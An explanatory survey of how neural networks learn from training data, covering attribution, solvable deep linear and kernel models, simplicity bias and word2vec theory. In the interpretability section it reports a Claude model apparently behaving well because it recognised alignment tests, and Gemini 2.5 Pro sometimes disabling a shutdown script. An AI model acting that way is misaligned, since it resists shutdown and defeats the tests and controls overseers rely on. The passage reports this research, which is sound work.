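# Explaining what neural networks learn from their training data: theory and engineering diagnostics

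## What it means to explain a network by its training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer starts these numbers at random values and changes them little by little so that the function's outputs on a collection of examples, the training data, come closer to the outputs its designers want. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions of parameters, and much of their training data is text from the web. Because the parameters start out random, nearly everything such a model can do comes from training. Explaining a behaviour by the training data means finding out what in the data produced it, and how.

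### Four ingredients and two steps of training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists four things that determine a trained network. The architecture is the form of the function the network computes, with the parameter values left unspecified. The data are examples, usually pairs of an input and a desired output. The task is expressed as a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule is a procedure for changing the parameters to reduce the loss, and it includes the random starting values and settings such as the size of each change.

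A network with one parameter, θ, and two training examples is enough to show how the four interact. The network multiplies its input by θ, so f(x) = θx. Example A has input 2 and desired output 6, and example B has input 1 and desired output 1. A fits perfectly at θ = 3 and B at θ = 1, so no value of θ fits both. The loss is half the squared error, summed over the examples, and training starts at θ = 1. The output on A is then 2, which is 4 too low, and the output on B is correct, so the loss is 8.

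The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. It points in the direction in which the loss rises, so the usual learning rule moves the parameters the opposite way: new θ = old θ − η × gradient, where η is the learning rate, here 0.1. For this loss, each example contributes its error times its input. A contributes −4 × 2 = −8 and B contributes 0, so θ moves to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the loss drops to 3.2. On the next step, A contributes −4.8 and B contributes +0.8 because the output on B is now too high. The total is −4, so θ moves to 2.2. Training converges to 2.6, where the two contributions cancel, whereas training on A alone would converge to 3.

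Large networks share two features with this small case. First, the gradient is a sum of contributions from individual training examples, which makes it possible to attribute part of the result to a single example. Second, each example's contribution depends on the parameters at that step. For instance, B contributed nothing to the first step, and its contribution to the second opposed A's.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Here it is the single number 5 (4 from A and 1 from B). Where the Hessian is small, the loss is nearly flat, and a slight push from one example can move the point where training settles a long way. A network with a billion parameters has a gradient with a billion entries and a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, far too many for any computer to store. In practice, engineers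 also estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent.

Developers train language models in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a broad corpus of text. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and a person or a program scores each one. The scores determine which kinds of output become more likely. This last stage complicates any explanation by data because the model learns partly from text it wrote itself. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at some point during training.

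None of this is secret in principle. As Simon and colleagues point out, whoever runs the training can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and they put the difficulty down to complexity: the interaction of the four ingredients is nonlinear and involves enormous numbers of quantities at once. (Outsiders are worse placed, since they rarely get to see the data behind a commercial model.)

### Three questions about the capital of France

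Suppose a language model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and someone wants to know what in its training data the answer came from. They could be asking about statistics, causes or resemblance, and these three questions can have different answers.

A statistical explanation uses regularities in the training data to predict a network's behaviour, without identifying specific documents. In any large corpus, "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" far more often than any other city does, so a network that reduces its prediction error will learn to rank Paris first. This kind of explanation can also predict, for instance, that the model will learn the capital of France sooner than that of a country the corpus hardly mentions.

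A causal explanation identifies the training examples that the answer depends on, in the counterfactual sense that the model would have answered differently without them. The effect of leaving out one example and retraining is called the leave-one-out effect. For a single sentence about Paris, it is probably close to zero, because thousands of other sentences state the same fact. Removing all of those sentences together may well change the answer. The answer can therefore depend on no document in particular when documents are removed one at a time, and on a specific set of ten thousand when they are removed together. Some of the documents that matter might not mention France. A list of other countries with their capitals, or a set of quiz questions, could have taught the model to answer such a question with only the name of a city.

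Resemblance is the easiest relationship to check, but it does not show that a document was the source of a model's output. A search of the corpus can find an encyclopaedia article containing the exact sentence the model produced, yet that article may be one of thousands whose removal would change nothing. If the search covers the live web, the best match may even be a page written after training ended.

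Researchers use the word "attribution" for the answer to either of the last two questions, which has caused confusion. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) proposed separate names in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution is a source that supports the output, and a contributive attribution is a training source that influenced the model to produce it. In their running example, an astronomy page can corroborate the figure of 3,475 kilometres for the moon's diameter whether or not the model was trained on that page. For both kinds, an evaluator scores each pair of a piece of output and a source, and every pair above some threshold counts as an attribution. An exact-match evaluator, for example, gives 1 if the output occurs verbatim in the source and 0 if it doesn't. This requires no knowledge of the model, whereas a contributive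 evaluator has to consider what the model would have produced without the source.

Which kind matters depends on the problem. A lawyer who gets a draft from a language model needs corroboration that it follows local law, and may also want to know which training documents the model borrowed from. Worledge and colleagues note that when an output is false, searching for citations does little to help correct the model. Influence scores, however, can single out documents whose content has no visible connection with the output. Memorisation calls for both kinds, because the training document must match the output word for word and also have strongly influenced it.

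### Why look at the training and not only at the weights

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that it is harder to explain a network by inspecting it after training than by looking at how it was trained. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can follow those lines, and engineers can vary them to build other systems. The trained network has millions of weights, and although all of them can be inspected, nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they grasped how it tells a cat from a dog.

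Lillicrap and Kording base their explanation on compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No such short list is known for the board game Go. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that still matter, and centuries of instructional books have not captured the game. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be more like Go, because the world they learned from is full of arbitrary detail. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a network that has learned them must store them, and a short description of the network will leave them out.

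They had some evidence for this. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not read even the compressed versions. They acknowledged that someone might yet find a useful intermediate language for describing trained networks, or prove that none can exist.

Lillicrap and Kording divide a network's origins into compact principles (architecture, loss, learning rule) and incompressible data. They say that the data, like the weights, can't be communicated. Someone could hear every image and label read aloud and still understand nothing of the whole. Their argument therefore supports explaining a network by its learning rule more than by its data, unless the data can be summarized in some way that the weights cannot. Simon and colleagues think this is often possible, because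 models in many cases appear to learn from a small set of summary statistics of the data. They consider it an open problem which statistics these are and whether they change during training. If a few statistics do suffice, the explanation can be short even though the full corpus is incompressible.

Naomi Saphra made a similar recommendation out of a different concern, that researchers would accept false explanations. *Interpretability Creationism* (2022) compares the study of finished networks to natural history before Darwin, when Europeans thought the small bird that feeds a cuckoo chick was a generous host. Only the cuckoo's evolutionary history shows that the bird is being tricked. Researchers who look inside a trained language model likewise find structures, such as a neuron that responds to one grammatical category, and assume that the model relies on them. Saphra objects that some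 structures may be left over from earlier in training. A language model at first behaves much like a table of short word sequences and learns more abstract linguistic patterns later, so an early structure could survive without serving any function, like the human tailbone. Experiments on the finished model don't fully settle whether it relies on a structure, because interfering with a network's internals puts it in a state that didn't occur in training, and that unfamiliar state may itself cause erratic behaviour.

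Saphra recommends that whatever one measures in the final model, one should also measure in several checkpoints. In an example from her own work, her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and the classifiers fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. The clusters might have been separate end states, or they might have been earlier and later stages of the same training path, with some runs slower than others. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supported the first explanation. A longer 2023 version of the essay, *Interpretability Creationism* in The Gradient, adds that some models did cross over to the better cluster. Saphra borrowed a phrase to express her general view in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), saying that "Nothing makes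 sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent."

A serious objection to this approach is that someone could know every document a model was trained on and every step of its training, and still not know what computation the finished model performs. A network trained on sums might have stored a table of answers or learned a procedure for carrying digits, and the list of training sums would be the same in both cases. Saphra's classifiers were trained on the same dataset with the same recipe and differed only in their random seed, yet they generalised in different ways. Simon and colleagues, who hope for a physics-like theory of training, concede that such a theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

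The objection refutes anyone who would replace inspection with training history. Saphra offers the history only as a supplement, and grants that causal claims need interventions and that some simple claims need only the finished model. Lillicrap and Kording come closer to proposing a replacement, but their reasons are practical, and the objection doesn't remove them. Even with a full description of the weights, an engineer would not know which documents to remove, or what the same recipe would produce from a different corpus.

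### Full explanation or methods that work

Work on these questions has two standards of success. A theoretical account derives what a network learns from stated assumptions about its data, architecture and training rule. It succeeds if the derivation is sound and real networks behave as it predicts. An engineering diagnostic is a procedure for finding which data caused a behaviour in an actual model or dataset. It succeeds if it works, for instance if removing the data it identifies removes the behaviour, even if no one understands why.

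A similar choice has recently divided mechanistic interpretability, a neighbouring field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable stand-in for it on current models (a "proxy task"), and try the simplest methods first.

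Disappointing results were a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of concepts that people can sometimes name. They made the rewriting more accurate but could not tell how useful the improvement was. When they tested the autoencoders on tasks, the results were mixed. Contrary to the team's prediction, classifiers built on the autoencoders generally did not hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

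Google DeepMind's favourite success used a much simpler method and came from Anthropic. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of its alignment tests, apparently because the model recognised them as tests. To suppress this recognition, Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity, from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it. Misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the vector itself could have carried some concept of misbehaviour and so induced the misbehaviour, but thinks this unlikely. Google DeepMind also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and clarified the prompt. After that the model always complied, and the team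 never needed to examine its internal activity.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and was speaking for himself, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program with print statements, and examining the mechanism to using a proper debugger. Each behavioural experiment gives only a little information, and the combined picture can be misleading. Examining the mechanism matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be hiding its aims. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

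Gao rejects the charge that the ambitious programme can't measure its progress. He says it has demanding measures, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest of them. He reports large gains on weaker ones. In 2022 the best-known account of one simple behaviour in a small language model needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. His group now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the newer result, because his group trains special models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier work studied a model that wasn't trained for that purpose. A commenter on the post raised the deeper objection that being certain of any answer about a network requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it, which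 involves more detail than any human can hold in mind.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind calls reverse-engineering one bet among several, does not want it to stop, and asks that it be judged by results on tasks. It also warns that a team that optimises too hard for a proxy task will end up fitting the task's quirks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review from 2026, finds this risk throughout the task-based approach. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* makes a third proposal, which is to delegate the understanding to an AI assistant. Researchers would train the assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, and force what it learns through a short list of concepts that a human can inspect. The remaining dispute is mostly about where researchers should spend their time next. Gao's point about indistinguishable hypotheses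 seems the strongest argument for the ambitious side, since no proxy task scored on behaviour alone could tell such hypotheses apart.

For explanations by training data, the two standards already overlap in places. Simon and colleagues give as an example of useful theory a family of methods for training data attribution, which score each training example by its contribution to a given behaviour. These methods rest on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are for a network by comparing its parameter gradients on them. The kernel comes from a theory of idealised networks, but an engineer can test the scores on a real network, and keep or discard them based on the result, without believing that the network satisfies the theory's assumptions.

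## Solvable models that predict what is learned first

An ordinary network's output is nonlinear in both its input and its parameters, and in general nobody can solve its training on paper. Theorists have therefore studied deep linear networks, which are nonlinear only in their parameters, and linearised networks, which are nonlinear only in their input. For both, they can calculate from a few statistics of the dataset, before any training, which patterns the network will learn and which it will learn first.

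### The deep linear network

A layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear function, so with two layers its output for an input x is W₂W₁x. W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, so the second layer doesn't let the network represent anything new. It does change training, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's current weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how such a network learns.

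With a squared-error loss, training depends on the data only through two matrices. The input correlation matrix is the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs x, and it records which input features occur together. The input-output correlation matrix is the sum of yxᵀ, where y is the desired output. Its entry in row i and column j is large if output i tends to be high when input j is high. Saxe and colleagues first assume whitened inputs, whose features are uncorrelated and equally strong, so the input correlation matrix is the identity. Training then depends on the dataset only through the input-output correlation matrix.

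The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. Suppose there are two training examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and desired outputs (2, 1) and (1, 2). The matrix then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its singular values are 3 and 1. The mode with s = 3 captures what the examples have in common and alone would produce the output (1.5, 1.5) for both. The mode with s = 1 captures how they differ, adding (0.5, −0.5) to the first output and (−0.5, 0.5) to the second.

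Now suppose that the initial weights line up with the modes, so that each mode passes through the network without mixing with the others. Each mode then has a single weight in each layer, p in the first and q in the second, and its current strength in the network is a = pq. The loss from this mode is ½(s − pq)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq), where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If p and q start out equal they stay equal, so p² and q² both equal a, and

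τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The factor (s − a) stops learning once the mode has reached its strength in the data. The factor a makes learning start slowly, since a mode that the network barely represents has a very small gradient. The mode's strength therefore follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau and then a rapid rise. A mode that starts at strength a₀ reaches half its final strength after time (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1).

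With a₀ = 0.001, the mode with s = 3 gets halfway at about 1.33τ and the mode with s = 1 at about 3.45τ. At 2.1τ the strong mode is 99% complete and the weak one only 6%, so the network gives almost the same answer, about (1.5, 1.5), for both examples and learns to tell them apart only later.

This order depends on the network's depth as well as the data. In a one-layer network with whitened inputs, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode reaches half its final value at 0.69τ, whatever its singular value. In the two-layer network, the strong mode is learned first because its early growth feeds back into its own gradient. Rhee, in *The Learning Mechanics Introduction to Neural Networks*, solves the one-layer case in full and finds a different kind of bias, which affects the final weights rather than the order of learning. When a network has more weights than examples, many settings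 of the weights fit the data perfectly, and training from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

The order can also determine what the network learns at all. If the hidden layer, the intermediate values between the two matrices, can represent only ten modes, training converges to the ten strongest and leaves out the rest. Stopping training early has a similar effect.

Saxe and colleagues checked their formula on 32 items with 1,000 properties each. They generated the properties from a five-level binary tree, so items on nearby branches shared more of them, much as two birds share more than a bird and a fish do. Starting from small random weights, a linear network followed the predicted curves closely. So did a nonlinear network that used the hyperbolic tangent, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. According to the review *Neural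 networks: from the perceptron to deep nets* (2023), a later analysis by Saxe and others used deep linear networks to reproduce several findings about how children acquire concepts, including that they learn broad categories before finer ones.

### What the solution depends on

Real inputs are rarely white. The solution still works if the main directions of variation in the input coincide with the input directions of the modes. For a mode whose input direction has variance d, the equation becomes τ da/dt = 2a(s − d·a). The mode levels off at s/d instead of s, but its early growth still depends only on s. Saxe and colleagues found that the two sets of directions roughly coincide in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When they don't coincide, the modes interact, and *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (2026) cites earlier work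 describing exact solutions for such data as broadly out of reach.

Adding a bias term to each unit, a constant that doesn't depend on the input, changes the early phase of learning. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) derives the dynamics for this case and finds that the network begins by giving every input the same answer, the one that fits best on average, as human learners often did.

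Without an aligned start, the equations contain extra terms through which modes compete for the hidden units, and this competition delays learning. In the simulations, however, small random weights gave nearly the same learning curves as aligned ones. The size of the initial weights matters much more, because the order in which modes are learned disappears if the weights are large.

Squared error gives each mode a definite target, s. Classifiers usually train on a logistic loss, which keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises, so a mode never has to level off. Simon and colleagues mention the corresponding results in their survey of the theory, but these concern where training ends. Many networks converge towards the decision boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples. Language models also use a logistic kind of loss, so the equation above does not directly apply to them.

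The derivation also replaces finite steps on small random batches with a smooth flow over the whole dataset. Noise from small batches seems to have little effect on the main conclusion, since in several studies it strengthened the preference for a few strong modes. The serious limitation is that a linear network cannot represent "one or the other but not both", however long it trains. Saxe and colleagues expected their solution to describe some nonlinear networks early in training, while small weights keep the hyperbolic tangent nearly linear, and to become inaccurate later.

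### The linearised network

The other simplification keeps the nonlinear functions and gives up the nonlinearity in the parameters. It starts from an ordinary network with random parameters θ₀ and approximates its output near that point by a straight line:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) may be a complicated function of x, but training doesn't change it. Training only sets the weight on each of the gradient's entries, so it is linear regression with one feature per network parameter.

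The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′), the similarity measure behind some attribution methods, is the dot product of two such lists, one for x and one for x′. When gradient descent takes a small step to correct an error on the training input x′, the output on x changes in proportion to K(x, x′). With squared error and small steps, the trained linearised network gives the same predictions as kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. An engineer can add a ridge penalty δ, which makes the function smoother but allows some error on the training data.

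A kernel also has modes. For a given distribution of inputs, it splits into functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures its weight in the kernel. For an ordinary fully connected network with inputs on a circle, the functions are sine and cosine waves, and slow waves generally have larger eigenvalues than fast ones. The kernel's modes and eigenvalues depend only on the architecture and the inputs, so the network's bias towards some functions exists before it is trained on any labels. In the deep linear network, the modes also depend on the desired outputs.

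Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, an earlier paper with the same first author as the survey, turned these preferences into a budget. They take one mode as the function to be learned, train on n random examples, and measure the overlap between the learned function and the target. They call the average overlap the learnability of the mode. It is 0 if the network has learned nothing of the mode and 1 if it has learned it completely. Their formula is

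learnability of mode i = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

The constant κ is a soft threshold. The network learns modes with eigenvalues far above κ almost completely and misses those far below it. The value of κ follows from the condition that the sum of all modes' learnabilities, plus δ/κ, equals n. Without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities alone sum to n, so each additional example raises their total by one.

Suppose there are six modes, with eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, and three training examples. Then κ = 0.1, and the modes in the three pairs have learnabilities of about 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, which add up to 3 over all six modes. With a fourth example, κ falls to about 0.029 and the learnabilities rise to about 0.97, 0.77 and 0.25. The middle pair gains most, because the top pair was already mostly learned and the bottom pair's eigenvalues are still below the threshold κ.

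The same quantities predict the test error. After three examples, the formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 if the target is one of the top modes, 0.90 if it is a middle mode, and 2.98 if it is a bottom mode. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. On a bottom mode, the network therefore does worse with three examples than with none, because it fits the few values it has seen with modes it learns more easily.

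### How well the formula fits trained networks

The conservation law, that learnabilities sum to n, is a theorem about kernel regression and holds exactly for any particular set of examples. The formula for each mode is an approximation that treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian random numbers with the same statistics. This assumption is false but seems to cause little error in most cases theorists have tried.

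Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared the predictions with kernel regression and with real networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units each. They used points on a circle, the corners of a high-dimensional cube, points on a sphere, and pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They plotted predicted learnability and test error against training set size, alongside measured values averaged over 15 to 30 runs, and they describe the agreement as good in all cases. In a further test on the cube, they narrowed the layers step by step. The predictions remained informative down to a width of 50, although the theory strictly describes only infinitely wide networks.

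These conditions were favourable. The networks trained on squared error and started with the theory's standard scaling, and the experimenters subtracted each network's initial output so that its output began at zero. They note that higher learning rates sped up training but tended to match the theory less well. The tests show that the formula applies beyond the infinite idealisation, but not how well it holds for a large model trained the way engineers usually train one, or for a model trained on a corpus of text.

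The budget describes which modes a network can learn from little data, while the deep linear network describes which it learns early. In the linearised network the two orders are the same, because the error on a mode with a larger eigenvalue also shrinks faster during training. *The Eigenlearning Framework* uses this to explain why networks trained on more or less data make nearly the same progress at first and then separate. Stopping early acts like a ridge penalty, so training time initially limits which modes the network has learned, and extra examples make no difference until later, when the number of examples becomes the limit and extra training no longer matters. An image network on CIFAR-10 and kernel regression on MNIST both showed this pattern, and for kernel regression the separation came at about the time the theory predicted.

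### Lazy and rich training

A linearised network is a good model only while the gradient list ∇f, and therefore the kernel, stays close to its initial value. A single mode of the deep linear network shows how large the error can be when the kernel changes. The mode's output is pq times its input, so its kernel is proportional to p² + q², the factor in the derivation above. As the strong mode grows from 0.001 to 3, this factor grows 3,000-fold, from 0.002 to 6. If the kernel is held at its initial value, the model predicts that the strong mode gets halfway to its final value at 347τ instead of 1.33τ. It also predicts that the weak mode gets halfway to its own final value at the same time.

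Now suppose p and q start at 100 and we subtract the initial output of 10,000. To raise the output by 3, each weight needs to move only to about 100.015, which changes the kernel by 0.03%, so the initial kernel predicts learning very accurately. Both modes also get halfway at the same moment, so the order in Saxe and colleagues' model depends on small initial weights.

Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second kind lazy. Nonlinear networks can also train in either way, and the scale of the output determines which. If the initial weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, a common choice, each weight in a very wide network hardly moves, but the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. If the last layer is smaller still, in proportion to one over the width, the weights have to move much further to produce the same output. The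 network's internal representation of each input then changes too, which theorists call feature learning.

The effect also occurs at finite width. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and others in which a network of 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the units' weights grew and clustered around the three directions that mattered. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

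A fixed kernel cannot reproduce the clustering, so it needs more data. Suppose the inputs have a thousand dimensions and the desired output depends on only two. A rich network can strengthen its weights in those two dimensions, which changes which inputs it treats as similar. A kernel network's measure of similarity is fixed before training and gives all thousand dimensions equal weight. For some targets of this kind, theorists have proved that networks which learn features need fewer examples than any kernel method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) similarly notes that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a very wide network converges but not how it learns features.

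The deep linear network changes its features during training but can only compute linear functions of its input, while the linearised network can fit complicated functions but keeps its features fixed. Simon and colleagues know of several models that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters and can still be solved under strong assumptions about the data, but they know of no common framework for them. They also cite recent evidence that language models stay nearly linear in their parameters during fine-tuning, so the linearised model may describe fine-tuning better than pretraining.

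### Simple functions first, and what "simple" means

Experiments on ordinary nonlinear networks agree with the broad prediction that networks learn simple patterns first. Kalimeris and colleagues, whose work *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews, found that a linear classifier could account for most of what a nonlinear network predicted early in training, and that the network learned more complex functions later. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves, without the usual assumptions about the structure of the data, that two-layer networks with small initial weights are biased toward simple patterns.

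The preference for simple features can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Some features could separate the classes with a straight boundary, while others needed a boundary in several pieces. When the complex features were scrambled after training, performance stayed perfect, but when the simplest one was scrambled, performance fell to about chance. The networks had ignored the complex features, and this held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent architectures. In related experiments, networks relied on the simple feature even when it separated the classes by a narrower gap than the complex one did. A pattern can therefore be present in every training example, and predict every label, without influencing the trained network.

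It is harder to say what these results have in common, because the literature uses several inequivalent notions of simplicity, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes. A deep linear network first learns the pattern with the largest singular value, which need not be simple in any ordinary sense. A kernel method on a circle first learns the lowest-frequency wave. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calls a solution simple if the network's activity over time has few basic elements, such as states it settles into and cycles it repeats.

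These measures can rank the same function differently. The parity function indicates whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A short sentence or a short program can describe it, but it is close to the hardest function for the kernel of any fully connected network to learn, because flipping any digit changes the answer. Simon, Dickens and colleagues derive how many examples a kernel needs. For strings of 21 digits, it needs at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings, to get the mean squared error below 0.25.

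Researchers also disagree about where the preference for simple functions comes from. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) distinguishes the architecture's preference before training from the tendency of gradient descent to fit slow variations before fast ones. Changing only the activation function can strengthen or weaken the architecture's preference. Experiments by Valle-Perez and colleagues, described in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), support a large role for the architecture. They estimated which functions would result from drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the training data perfectly. The result correlated well with the functions that gradient descent found, even though random drawing involves no learning order. This counts against an explanation based entirely on training dynamics, but given only a correlation,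 architecture and training dynamics could both contribute.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of simplicity under which the preferred function depends on the amount of training data. It adds the length of a function's description to the length needed to record the training labels once the function is known, and the preferred function is the one with the smallest total. A complex function has a longer description, so it is preferred only if it shortens the record of the labels by more than the added length. With few examples, a crude shortcut often gives the smallest total, while with more examples a complex feature that makes fewer mistakes does. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor would. More data did not always help, because some complex features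 are accurate in the training environment but unreliable elsewhere, and a network trained on fewer examples does not learn them.

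## Theories tested on natural images and text

Theorists have tested their solutions for deep linear and linearised networks mostly on synthetic data and small image sets. Several newer theories start from statistics of real text or images. They predict which features word embeddings learn, how quickly a language model improves as its corpus grows, and which pictures an image generator produces.

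### Word embeddings from a table of counts

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, gives every word in a vocabulary a list of a few hundred numbers, called its embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings so that their dot product is high for two words that often appear near each other and low for two words drawn at random. The embeddings also support analogies, although they aren't trained to. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

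Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, derived the embeddings from counts of which words occur together. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The theory uses the relative deviation from this:

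Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

A pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts has M = 0. If it occurs together three times as often, M = 1, and if it never does, M = −2.

Training then amounts to choosing embeddings whose dot products match M as closely as possible. With 10,000 words and only 200 numbers per word, an exact match is impossible, and the closest match keeps the 200 eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every word a score, and words with similar scores tend to come from the same kind of text. The embeddings start from small random values and learn the eigenvectors one at a time. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grows along the same S-shaped curve as a mode of the deep linear network. The embeddings learn it at about time (1/λ) × ln(λ/s²), where s² is its initial strength, so doubling the eigenvalue roughly halves the time.

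Word2vec is a two-layer linear network. Saxe and colleagues' solution held only for certain kinds of input, but the new one holds for any corpus because each input is a single word and the input vectors for different words are orthogonal.

Karkada and colleagues made two approximations in their theory. They replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler polynomial that agrees with it when the embeddings are small, and they weighted the word pairs so that very common ones don't dominate. To measure the effect, they trained the original and the simplified model on two billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English Wikipedia. Word2vec completed 68.0% of the analogies in a standard test, and the simplified model completed 65.1%. Embeddings computed directly from M, without training, reached 66.3%. The order and timing of learning also agreed well with the formula, although word2vec's directions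 mixed slightly during training.

Theorists already knew that word2vec with unlimited embedding size would reproduce log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) instead of M. The two are close for word pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts, but the logarithm goes to minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, and a least-squares fit uses far too much of its capacity on those. Embeddings from this fit completed only 8.4% of the analogies. The theory had to include the limited embedding size from the start, because adding it at the end gave the wrong features.

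Many of the features have a recognizable theme. The words closest to the first direction are personal names such as "jones" and "scott", those closest to the second relate to government, and those closest to the third relate to geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. By the hundredth direction, no theme is visible. The difference between two related words, such as "went" and "going", lies mostly in a few strong directions, and the many weaker ones that the model learns later add mainly noise.

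An engineer can find out how a different corpus would change these embeddings by recounting the words and recomputing M, which takes about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Language models predict the next token instead of scoring pairs. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified version of that task and again finds that the model learns larger singular values first under a squared-error loss. But with a reweighted loss, the model learns them all at the same time. The statistics determine what there is to learn, but the order of learning also depends on the loss.

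### Why the months form a circle

Researchers have found that the internal activity of large language models represents the twelve months in a circle, historical years along a curve, and places in positions from which a linear formula can recover their latitude and longitude. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to a regularity in text. For example, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so January appears with March about as often as June appears with August.

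The four seasons show why this produces a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. Each row of M is the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any matrix with this pattern are waves around the year. The constant wave (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.9, but it is the same for every season and disappears when we subtract the average embedding. Two once-a-year waves, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), have eigenvalue 0.9, and a twice-a-year wave has 0.3. If we plot the seasons by their values on the two once-a-year waves, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), in order around a circle.

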